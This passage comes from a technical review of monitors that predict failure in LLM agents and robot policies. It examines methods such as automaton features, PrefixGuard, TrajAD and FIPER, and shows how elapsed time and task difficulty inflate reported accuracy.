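Cho and colleagues got much better results when they used the automaton to compute features for a classifier instead of using it to judge runs directly. For each state, they recorded how often a run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. They added five measures of surprise, such as the average and the maximum, and trained the classifier on all these features with outcome labels. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets. It was highest on customer service for a telephone company, and it was 0.80 on SWE-agent.

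These figures are for complete runs. On SWE-agent, a simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.77 on complete runs, 0.73 on the first half of each run and 0.66 on the first quarter, so some warning signs appear early.

The finished monitor thus has a labeled reference. An automaton built from all runs supplies the measurements, and the outcome labels determine which ones count as signs of failure. The labels probably matter more than the automaton. On SWE-agent, a classifier using only action counts and simple sequence statistics reached 0.793, and the same kind of classifier reached 0.813 with features for each automaton state. Part of that small gain may come from message lengths and errors, which the simpler features left out.

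The map can also include outcomes. Le (2026) models agent runs as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next, with success and failure as separate end states. Suppose an agent always runs a test after an edit. After the test, it returns to editing 50% of the time, and the run ends in success 20% of the time and in failure 30% of the time. Then 60% of the runs that reach the test will eventually fail. This stays true however common the loop is, so a failure pattern no longer looks safe just because it is frequent.

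### Successes alone compared with all runs

Cho and colleagues also built separate automata from successful and failed SWE-agent runs, and they call the two structures "largely disjoint". The success automaton had 9 states and 16 arrows, while the failure automaton had 25 states and 60 arrows. Of all the arrows that appeared in either automaton, 20.6% appeared in both.

The similarity of 0.206 is low mainly because the failure automaton is so much larger, with 60 arrows to the success automaton's 16. The two share 13 arrows (13/(16 + 60 − 13) = 0.206), so 13 of the 16 success arrows also occur in failures. Even if all 16 did, the similarity would be only 0.267. The log has about five times as many failures as successes, which gives rare arrows more chances to appear, and the 16 states found only in failures come from rare forms of tool output.

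A success-only automaton would flag a failed run that used one of the 47 arrows that appear in no successful run. It would miss failures that keep to the usual arrows, and these may be numerous. When Cho and colleagues grouped the failed SWE-agent runs by their features, 56% were short runs in which the agent nearly always submitted a fix, as in successful runs, but the fix was wrong. On τ²-bench, the success and failure automata were identical, so leaving out the failures would not change which runs fit the automaton.

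Another test compared the two kinds of reference directly, but on a different task. GPT-4.1 mini received a description of an automaton and predicted an agent's next action in retail customer service. Its accuracy was 50.3% with an automaton built from successful runs and 52.2% with one built from all runs, described in the same format, a difference of about 21 of 1,095 predictions. A shorter description of the all-run automaton raised accuracy to 65.1%, so the format of the description affected accuracy far more than the choice of runs did.

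This result is about predicting the next action, not failure. Predicting a failing agent's next action well can even make a novelty score worse at detecting the failure, because actions the model expects get low surprise scores.

The appendices contain no equivalent test on failure. The closest one scores each SWE-agent run by the likelihood ratio between its transitions in successes and in failures. This score gave an AUROC of 0.626, but it uses both successful and failed runs. It is also unclear which runs supplied the probabilities for the surprise features, because the main text estimates them from the training runs, while one appendix uses the symbol that elsewhere stands for successes alone. A direct test would compute the same surprise score with counts from successes and then with counts from all runs, and compare how well each version separates failed from successful runs.

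### When most runs fail

Cho and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules that operate during a run. The main rule raises an alarm when the agent returns too often to states it has already visited. On SWE-agent, the alarms came after 32% of the run on average, and the monitor had an F1 score of 0.904. Here P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures caught:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

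The monitor's F1 score was 0.904, but 337 of the 400 test runs failed, so flagging every run would be correct 84.3% of the time and score 0.914. Cho and colleagues report the 0.914 figure and say that the high failure rate dominates the score. The published rates imply that the monitor flagged about 375 runs, made up of 322 failures and 53 of the 63 successes, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 56%.

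If a share r of runs fail, flagging every run gives an F1 of 2r/(1 + r). The next table compares this with the monitor's F1 on the four datasets where Cho and colleagues tested it. SWE-smith consists of artificially created coding tasks.

| Dataset | Runs that fail | Monitor's F1 | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84% | 0.904 | 0.914 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 60% | 0.776 | 0.75 |
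| τ²-bench, retail | 33% | 0.409 | 0.49 |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 0.276 | 0.276 |

The monitor beat this trivial strategy only on the airline runs. On SWE-smith, it apparently flagged everything.

Choosing a threshold by F1 can also lead an engineer to the wrong monitor. With a stricter limit on revisited states, the SWE-agent monitor caught about 131 of the 337 failures and flagged only 6 of the 63 successes. Its balanced accuracy rose to about 65%, but F1 fell to 0.553. The alarms came later, after 63% of the run on average. However, an operator could take them seriously, whereas the version with the higher F1 would interrupt almost every run.

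### Training on final outcomes: PrefixGuard

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the risk of failure after every step. Like SAFE, the robot monitor, it needs only the final outcome of each training run. The engineer chooses a horizon, such as three steps, and a step counts as a warning example if the run fails within that many more steps. With an infinite horizon, every step of a failed run counts.

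Unlike Cho and colleagues' automaton, PrefixGuard uses the words in each step, including the tool's reply. It learns to sort steps into 16 or 32 categories, and a network with memory turns the sequence so far into a risk score. Conformal prediction then uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

The main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of steps that count as warning examples, so the baseline differs between benchmarks. The table shows results for the infinite horizon. The success-only detector compares the mix of actions so far with the mixes found in successful runs, and it beat two other success-only detectors on every benchmark. The simple labeled network was trained on outcomes but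 received only each tool's name and status.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Success-only detector | Simple labeled network | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 0.434 | 0.557 | 0.720 | 0.855 |
| WebArena | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.888 | 0.953 |
| SkillsBench | 0.769 | 0.821 | 0.870 | 0.967 |
| TerminalBench | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.886 | 0.963 |

This comparison evaluates success-only and labeled monitors on the same runs, which SAFE's tests did not do. The success-only detector and the simple network both use coarse action codes, so much of the gap between them probably comes from the labels, although the two models also differ in design. PrefixGuard improves on the simple network mostly because it reads the full steps. A version that used the words directly instead of the learned categories did slightly better still.

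The detectors differ more in when they raise alarms. On τ²-Bench, the success-only detector caught every failed run and flagged 9% of successes, but its alarms came with an average of only 8% of the run remaining, about one step in a run of typical length. PrefixGuard caught 88% of failures and flagged 11% of successes. Its alarms came with an average of 55% of the run remaining, even with missed failures counted as zero.

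Results were weaker on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, where PrefixGuard caught 66% of failures. Every task in the test sets also appears in the training data, so some of PrefixGuard's accuracy may come from learning which tasks are hard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how it performs on new tasks or agents.

τ²-Bench also contains corrupt successes. Huang and colleagues checked 265 retail runs that the benchmark had counted as successes and found that 21 broke at least one of five rules for using the tools.

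They also condensed the monitor into an automaton. Cho and colleagues merge two histories that end in the same action, whereas Huang and colleagues merge two histories, u and v, if runs with those histories fail about equally often and continue to do so after the same next steps. The difference between the two failure rates may be at most

√(½ ln(2/η)) × (1/√n_u + 1/√n_v)

where n_u and n_v are the numbers of recorded examples and η is 0.05. With 100 examples of each, the rates may differ by 27 percentage points, and with 10,000 of each, by less than 3. A frequent failure therefore gets a state with a high risk instead of blending into ordinary behavior.

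These automata had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the network's score on the main measure. But on WebArena they never raised an alarm. Between 11% and 46% of the successful calibration runs passed through the state with the highest risk, so raising an alarm there would push the false-alarm rate above the 10% target. All runs in a state get the same risk score, so the monitor can't flag only the worst of them.

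### Making failures by altering good runs

Real failures rarely come with a label for the step that caused them. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create failures instead. They alter one step of a good run and have a language model write the rest so that it follows from the error. Since they chose the altered step, they know where each run goes wrong.

About a third of the altered runs fail because of bad reasoning or a wrong tool call. Another third contain needless loops or detours, and in the rest the agent continues even though the task is impossible or already finished. With the originals, there are 63,484 runs, half normal and half altered. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the error type in 96.2% of cases and with the error's location in 94.5%.

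Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 90% of these runs. Training raised its F1 on the remaining runs, averaged over normal and altered ones, from 70.4% to 81.8%. Flagging every run would score only 33% on this measure, so the base rate does not explain the result. The trained model also identified the faulty step and its content in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. A model trained without any tasks set in simulated physical environments had an F1 of 83.1% on those tasks but located the error in only 38.3% of cases.

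TrajAD is meant to flag some successful runs, such as those that complete the task after a needless detour. This can be useful for saving time and money, but these labels don't correspond to success and failure, so the F1 doesn't measure failure prediction.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses altered runs differently. Its monitor trains on 5,752 good runs alone, learning to match each task with its own run rather than with runs from other tasks, and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other good runs, then used these altered runs to set the threshold and test the monitor. In one example, an agent handling a customer's phone contract also searches for new apps to download.

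The monitor had an F1 of 0.88 on one dataset of altered and normal runs and 0.94 on another, while simpler detectors scored at most 0.69 on the two combined. It flagged about 5% of the normal runs. Advani also tested it on failures from outside sources, and it caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of the 184 failed runs in Who&When. These sets contain no normal runs, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would catch 100%. Their format also differs from that of the training runs, so the monitor may have reacted to the format rather than to the failures.

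### Do artificial failures resemble real ones?

Advani acknowledges that relying on failures written by GPT-5 risks circularity. Setting the threshold and testing the monitor on the same kind of alteration shows only that the monitor detects that alteration, which may have little in common with an agent's own mistakes.

Huang and colleagues studied real mistakes by having AI agents review 500 failed runs from PrefixGuard's four benchmarks. In 160 runs, the agent under review stopped with a known problem unresolved. In 119, it repeated a repair that hadn't worked, and in 113 it fixed part of the problem but left another part undone. Some runs fit more than one group, and 147 contained too little evidence to judge. Only 23 involved repeated misuse of a tool, and in 16 of those the agent later recovered.

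Some artificial failures resemble these. TrajAD's loops look somewhat like repeated repairs, and its impossible tasks may produce similar dead ends. But in many real failures, the agent leaves out a step it needed to take. In one τ²-Bench run, a customer couldn't send picture messages, and the agent tried several repairs without ever switching the phone from its 2G network setting. Inserting wrong steps into a good run can't create a failure like this. TrajAD's method also requires the rest of the run to follow from the error, so few of its examples show an agent recovering from a mistake. A monitor trained on such data may raise an alarm at the first rejected tool call.

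A monitor can also learn to recognize how the failures were made. In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote everything after the altered step in each failed run, while the normal runs are originals. A classifier could partly tell the two apart by writing style, even on a new type of task if the same model wrote the endings there. One could test for this by having that model rewrite the endings of good runs without adding an error, then counting how many the monitor flags.

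Artificial failures are still useful because they provide exact error locations and examples of mistakes too rare to collect. Neither paper tests whether they can replace real failures. Such a test would train a monitor on altered runs, then measure detection and false alarms on an agent's own failed and successful attempts at the same tasks. PrefixGuard's 10,832 runs from τ²-Bench contain both outcomes and would be enough for this test.

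## What a monitor's score may measure instead: elapsed time and task difficulty

A monitor can score well on real failures and successes without detecting what went wrong. In most robot tests, a successful episode ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed one runs until the time limit. A monitor that uses only elapsed time can therefore separate failures from successes by raising an alarm when an episode runs long. For language agents, a predictor can score well by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

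### A clock as a failure detector

For *EgoOddball*, their audit of robot monitors, Li and colleagues built a clock whose score is the number of steps since the episode began. They tested this clock against Sentinel, a monitor that compares the policy's plans and consults a vision-language model, on Sentinel's test with a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. The ten successful episodes ended after 12 to 24 steps and the ten failed ones after 40 to 84. With a threshold of 22.2 steps, set by Sentinel's own calibration rule, the clock caught all ten failures and flagged two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. Sentinel classified only one more episode correctly.

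The lengths of the test episodes determine how well any rule of this kind can do. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful episodes that have ended by step τ, and F_F(τ) the share of failed ones. An alarm just after step τ goes off in every episode that lasts longer, so it catches a share 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves a share F_S(τ) of the successes alone. The average of the two is

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

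The ceiling is the value at the step where the gap between F_S and F_F is largest.

A hypothetical test has ten successful episodes and ten failed ones, each limited to 60 steps. Six successes end at step 30, three at step 40 and one at step 55. One failure ends at step 30, one at step 40 and two at step 55, while the other six run to the limit.

| Alarm just after | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy |
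|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 75% |
| Step 40 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 85% |
| Step 55 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

The ceiling here is 85%. If every success ended before any failure did, it would be 100%.

Li and colleagues calculated this ceiling for 25 sets of episodes released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and it was at least 76% in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful episodes also ran to the time limit, so length was of little use for predicting the outcome. The 25 sets aren't independent, since 13 are variants of one block-pushing task and the chair episodes may appear twice. The ceiling is the highest score a monitor could get from elapsed time alone, so a high ceiling doesn't prove that a monitor uses elapsed time.

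### Why a success-only threshold makes late steps suspicious

The ceiling uses the lengths of the test episodes, which an engineer doesn't know in advance. But successes are short, so calibrating on them still gives the clock a usable threshold. If the threshold is constant, the clock raises an alarm once an episode outlasts nearly all the calibration successes; if it changes during the episode, the alarm comes only once the episode outlasts the longest of them.

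The same thing can happen to a monitor that uses cameras or planned movements, especially if its score is a running total, as in Sentinel and one version of SAFE.

Calibrating on all episodes would keep the clock from detecting failures. In the invented test, 6 of the 20 episodes run to the 60-step limit, so the 95th percentile of all lengths is 60 steps and the clock never raises an alarm. However, the failures in the calibration set would also raise the threshold for real signs of trouble, making them harder to detect.

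To isolate the effect of the stopping rule, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated episodes of the robot policy GR00T N1.7. When they scored every episode up to a fixed time limit, elapsed time alone distinguished failures from successes with a balanced accuracy of 50%. When they cut the same recordings off at the moment of success, balanced accuracy rose to 96.5%. They acknowledge that this result is nearly guaranteed, because every failure ran to the time limit. The experiment mainly confirmed that successes usually finish well before the limit.

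A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, and an alarm for an overdue robot can be useful. But a timer can provide that alarm, so a more complex monitor should be judged by what it adds to a timer.

### What FIPER adds to a clock

Li and colleagues evaluated the clock with FIPER's published code, using the same calibration episodes and the same procedure for choosing settings. They also used time-weighted accuracy, a measure from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that works like balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. An alarm halfway through the maximum episode length earns half credit.

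The last column of the table shows FIPER's balanced accuracy at a quarter of the maximum episode length, among episodes still running. The clock scores exactly 50% at that point because all of these episodes have run for the same amount of time.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: clock | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted: clock | Time-weighted: FIPER | FIPER at the quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
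| Sorting | 72.6% | 66.1% | 51.1% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
| Stacking | 50.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| T-shaped block | 97.1% | 71.2% | 52.5% | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 49.8% | 67.6% | 66.9% |
| Chair | 100% | 96.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | too few episodes |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. On the stacking task it never raised an alarm, apparently because one successful calibration episode lasted as long as any test episode. A constant threshold at the 95th percentile of calibration episode lengths would have caught 99% of the stacking failures and flagged 3.5% of the successes.

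On the T-shaped block, FIPER and the clock both caught nearly every failure, but the clock did better because it raised no alarm on 94% of successes, compared with only 44% for FIPER. Still, FIPER doesn't simply track elapsed time, since only about a fifth of its alarms on failed episodes came after the time by which 95% of calibration successes had finished. Early alarms aren't necessarily informative, however. At the quarter mark, FIPER's balanced accuracy on this task was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

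Time-weighted accuracy is more favorable to FIPER. The calibrated clock never scored significantly higher than FIPER on this measure, and it scored clearly lower for stacking and the rope. This is good evidence that FIPER provides information a calibrated clock doesn't, although the rope task had only 20 test episodes. Time-weighted accuracy doesn't entirely remove the effect of episode length. A clock with the best alarm step chosen in hindsight would still beat FIPER on stacking (64.6%) and the T-shaped block (57.0%).

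Sentinel's own tests with the T-shaped block gave a similar result. Under Sentinel's calibration rule, the clock's balanced accuracy was between 89% and 100% across ten settings, and neither the plan comparison nor the vision-language models were clearly better than the clock in any of them. At the quarter mark, the plan comparison scored between 49% and 63%.

### Comparing episodes of equal length

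One remedy is to cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one, as *SAFE* does when it computes AUROC. On SAFE's simulated episodes, this lowered the clock's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.59. A simple score based on the policy's confidence in its own outputs fell from 0.88 to 0.63, which means that much of its apparent accuracy had come from episode length. The clock stayed above 0.5 because the test pooled tasks with different lengths and failure rates.

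Cutting every episode to the length of the shortest can remove most of the data from longer episodes. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest episode was only 16 to 24% of the maximum length, so this method can test only very early prediction on those tasks. Comparing only the episodes still running at a chosen step allows tests later in the episode, but the successes among them are the slow ones, which may be unusual in other ways.

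*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same problem on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks. Successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones took 28, and the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. When limited to the first five planning steps, which every episode reached, four detectors scored between 0.444 and 0.629. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, every monitor tested on the Spatial tasks had an AUROC of 1.00, which is hard to interpret if counting steps can do as well. For another policy, the same paper used only the first six or eight frames, where episode length alone scores 0.50.

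Camera images can still help predict failure once length is held constant. In the GR00T episodes, the distance between the current image and images from successes had AUROCs of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68 at one, two and three quarters of the time limit. But the robot's movements may provide much of the same information. In a separate test with 1,248 episodes, Li and colleagues added image novelty to a predictor that already used the robot's state and past movements. AUROC rose by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. The policy chooses its movements partly from camera images, so this test measures the benefit of adding an image check, not the value of vision as a whole.

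### More novelty, worse failure detection

A small pilot by Li and colleagues separates novelty from failure more directly. They darkened, blurred or partly covered the images from the 20 recorded chair episodes. The robot didn't repeat the task, so the outcomes stayed the same. The novelty score measured how far each image was from the five most similar images in a set of successful episodes. The pilot used only the first 12 steps, which every episode reached, so episode length couldn't affect the scores.

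| Change to the images | Average novelty | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 0.94 |
| Brightness reduced to 70% | 0.040 | 0.94 |
| Brightness reduced to 30% | 0.092 | 0.77 |
| Strong blur | 0.240 | 0.47 |
| Black square over a quarter of the image | 0.433 | 0.33 |

The black square made the images about 13 times as novel, yet the score became useless for detecting failure, possibly because the square moves images from both successes and failures away from the reference and hides the smaller differences between them. With only 20 episodes, the 95% interval for the last AUROC runs from 0.10 to 0.58, so it may not be below chance, but the drop from 0.94 is much clearer.

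### Hard tasks and failing runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for language agents. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores what happens during a run and scores it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and ranks one incorrectly. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten attempts have the same score.

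A reference built only from successes can produce the same effect. Nine of the ten successes come from the easy task, so a monitor fitted to them may rate every run of the hard task as novel, including the one that succeeds. A classifier trained on outcome labels can also learn to distinguish the easy task from the hard one. Neither monitor would help an operator decide which attempt at the hard task to stop, even though both would seem to predict failure.

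The usual AUROC combines two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

Here w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same model on the same task. It is 18% in the example, but less than 0.07% in each of the large datasets for which the study reports it. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing about the comparison they need from a pooled AUROC on such data.

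To make that comparison, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used datasets in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. These included about 80,000 SWE-agent runs by three Llama models and 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The within-task score uses only the model-task combinations that had both successful and failed runs. These made up 22% of the combinations in the first dataset and 28% in the second.

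| Information used | Dataset | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, nothing from the run | SWE-agent | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 20 turns of the run | SWE-agent | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| First 2 to 20 turns of the run | Qwen3-Coder | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |

After five turns of a SWE-agent run, a little under a quarter of the predictor's advantage over guessing remains when runs are compared only with others of the same task. After 20 turns, about 60% remains. For the stronger model, none remains. In a third dataset with 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. This pattern suggests that failures of capable agents are harder to recognize from the run, although the models also differ in many other ways.

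The researchers also rebuilt the automaton classifier that Cho and colleagues developed from agent traces. It matched the original on complete SWE-agent runs, with an AUROC of 0.81. After one turn, it scored 0.565 when runs from all tasks were pooled and 0.507 when comparing runs of the same task. Testing it on the first quarter of each run inflated its score, because finding the quarter point requires knowing how long the run will last. It scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Total run length alone scored 0.61.

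Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting within-task AUROC, the weight w and the gap between the pooled and within-task scores. They also recommend testing monitors after fixed numbers of turns and comparing any rule for stopping runs with a rule for choosing tasks under the same computing budget. In a replay of recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens, the agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated difficulty and 53 when it took them in turn. With another model, adding a monitor that could stop runs after five turns didn't increase the number solved. Stopping runs early helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, and the early monitors they tested scored around 0.50 to 0.55. The replay used each task's recorded average token use, which wouldn't be available for a new task, so the gain from choosing tasks would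 probably be smaller in practice.

### Is an alarm worth acting on?

Even an alarm that correctly predicts failure may come too late to help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the full state of a simulated robot every 8 or 10 steps and restarting it from those states 128,340 times. After some restarts the policy just continued, while after others the robot first followed a short recovery script of pausing, releasing any object it might be holding and backing away.

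A saved state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate gave the robot at least a 50% chance of finishing in the remaining time. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on altered tasks. Only 14 of those failures contained a recoverable state if the policy continued alone, but 34 did if the script was also available. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the script instead reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 to 43, out of 51.

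When both responses were available, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 64 of 220. A monitor that raised an alarm when the gripper had stopped making progress did so at step 133 on average. By then, an operator could do little except stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again.

Whether that saves time depends on the false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give a reset a weight of 1 and a typical successful episode a weight of 0.1. By their figures, OpenVLA-OFT fails about 137 of 1,000 attempts, and the progress monitor catches 121 of those failures. Stopping each one saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets, for a total saving of 11 resets. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat a task it would have completed. The monitor therefore breaks even at about nine false alarms, or 1% of the successes. It flagged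 7.25% of them, about 63 episodes, which added the equivalent of 78 resets.

Several monitors were scored on five common measures of detection and timing, and 61 of 75 results were favorable. But acting on the alarms wasn't clearly better than never intervening in any of 15 cases. These counts come from overlapping tests, so the 75 results aren't independent. In the two main tests, even a detector that caught every failure at the first step could flag only 2.0 to 3.3% of successes before acting on its alarms became worse than never intervening.

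Elapsed time also inflated the detection scores in this study. All the failures ran to the time limit, so counting steps gave an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor scored 0.979 on full episodes but 0.637 on early segments of equal length for each task.

These costs apply to failures that only waste time. Preventing a failure that breaks something or injures someone would be worth far more than 0.09 resets. The tradeoff also changes when failures are common. Some monitors slightly lowered costs for weakened policies, including a policy that failed in 34% of episodes.

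### Which earlier comparisons hold up

FIPER's results on the T-shaped block are no longer good evidence that it recognizes failures in familiar conditions. It caught 98% of those failures and beat a perfect novelty detector, but the clock also did both. Its results on stacking and the rope are stronger evidence, because they remain ahead of the clock when early alarms score higher. Sentinel's success with resized boxes is uncertain. Its plan comparison flagged few of the harmless novelties there, but it used a running total, which can grow with elapsed time, and the clock audit didn't include those episodes.

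The evidence that outcome labels help is also weaker than it looked. PrefixGuard's tests on language agents were the most direct comparison of monitors trained only on successes with monitors trained on outcome labels. But its label-trained network may partly have learned which tasks are hard, and that can be enough for a high score. On τ²-bench, a predictor given only the results of an agent's other attempts at the same task had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 settings. A comparison of PrefixGuard with success-only detectors on runs of the same task would show how much of its advantage comes from recognizing a failing run. Task difficulty may also explain part of the automaton classifier's AUROC of 0.94 on telephone customer service.

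SAFE's results on the real robot, including its sharp drop in performance on unseen tasks, are more trustworthy than its results in simulation. In simulation with the policy π0-FAST, SAFE's two versions had AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.93 on seen tasks, but Li and colleagues got 0.843 on the released episodes using only each task's failure rate. On the real robot, every task had the same failure rate and the episodes within each task were equally long, so neither elapsed time nor task difficulty could help predict failure.

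Most of the evidence against novelty scores still holds. In familiar conditions, FAIL-Detect's scores flagged failures barely more often than successes, even though longer failed episodes would have given them more chances to raise an alarm. With new background objects, one of the scores flagged most successes, and its alarms on failed episodes came almost as soon as the episodes began, so elapsed time can't explain its alarms. The driving monitors' results are also largely unaffected, because their tests compared short windows of equal length and the car went back on the track after a crash. One-class Agent Tracing ranked steps within the same failed run, so task difficulty can't explain why it outperformed the language models.
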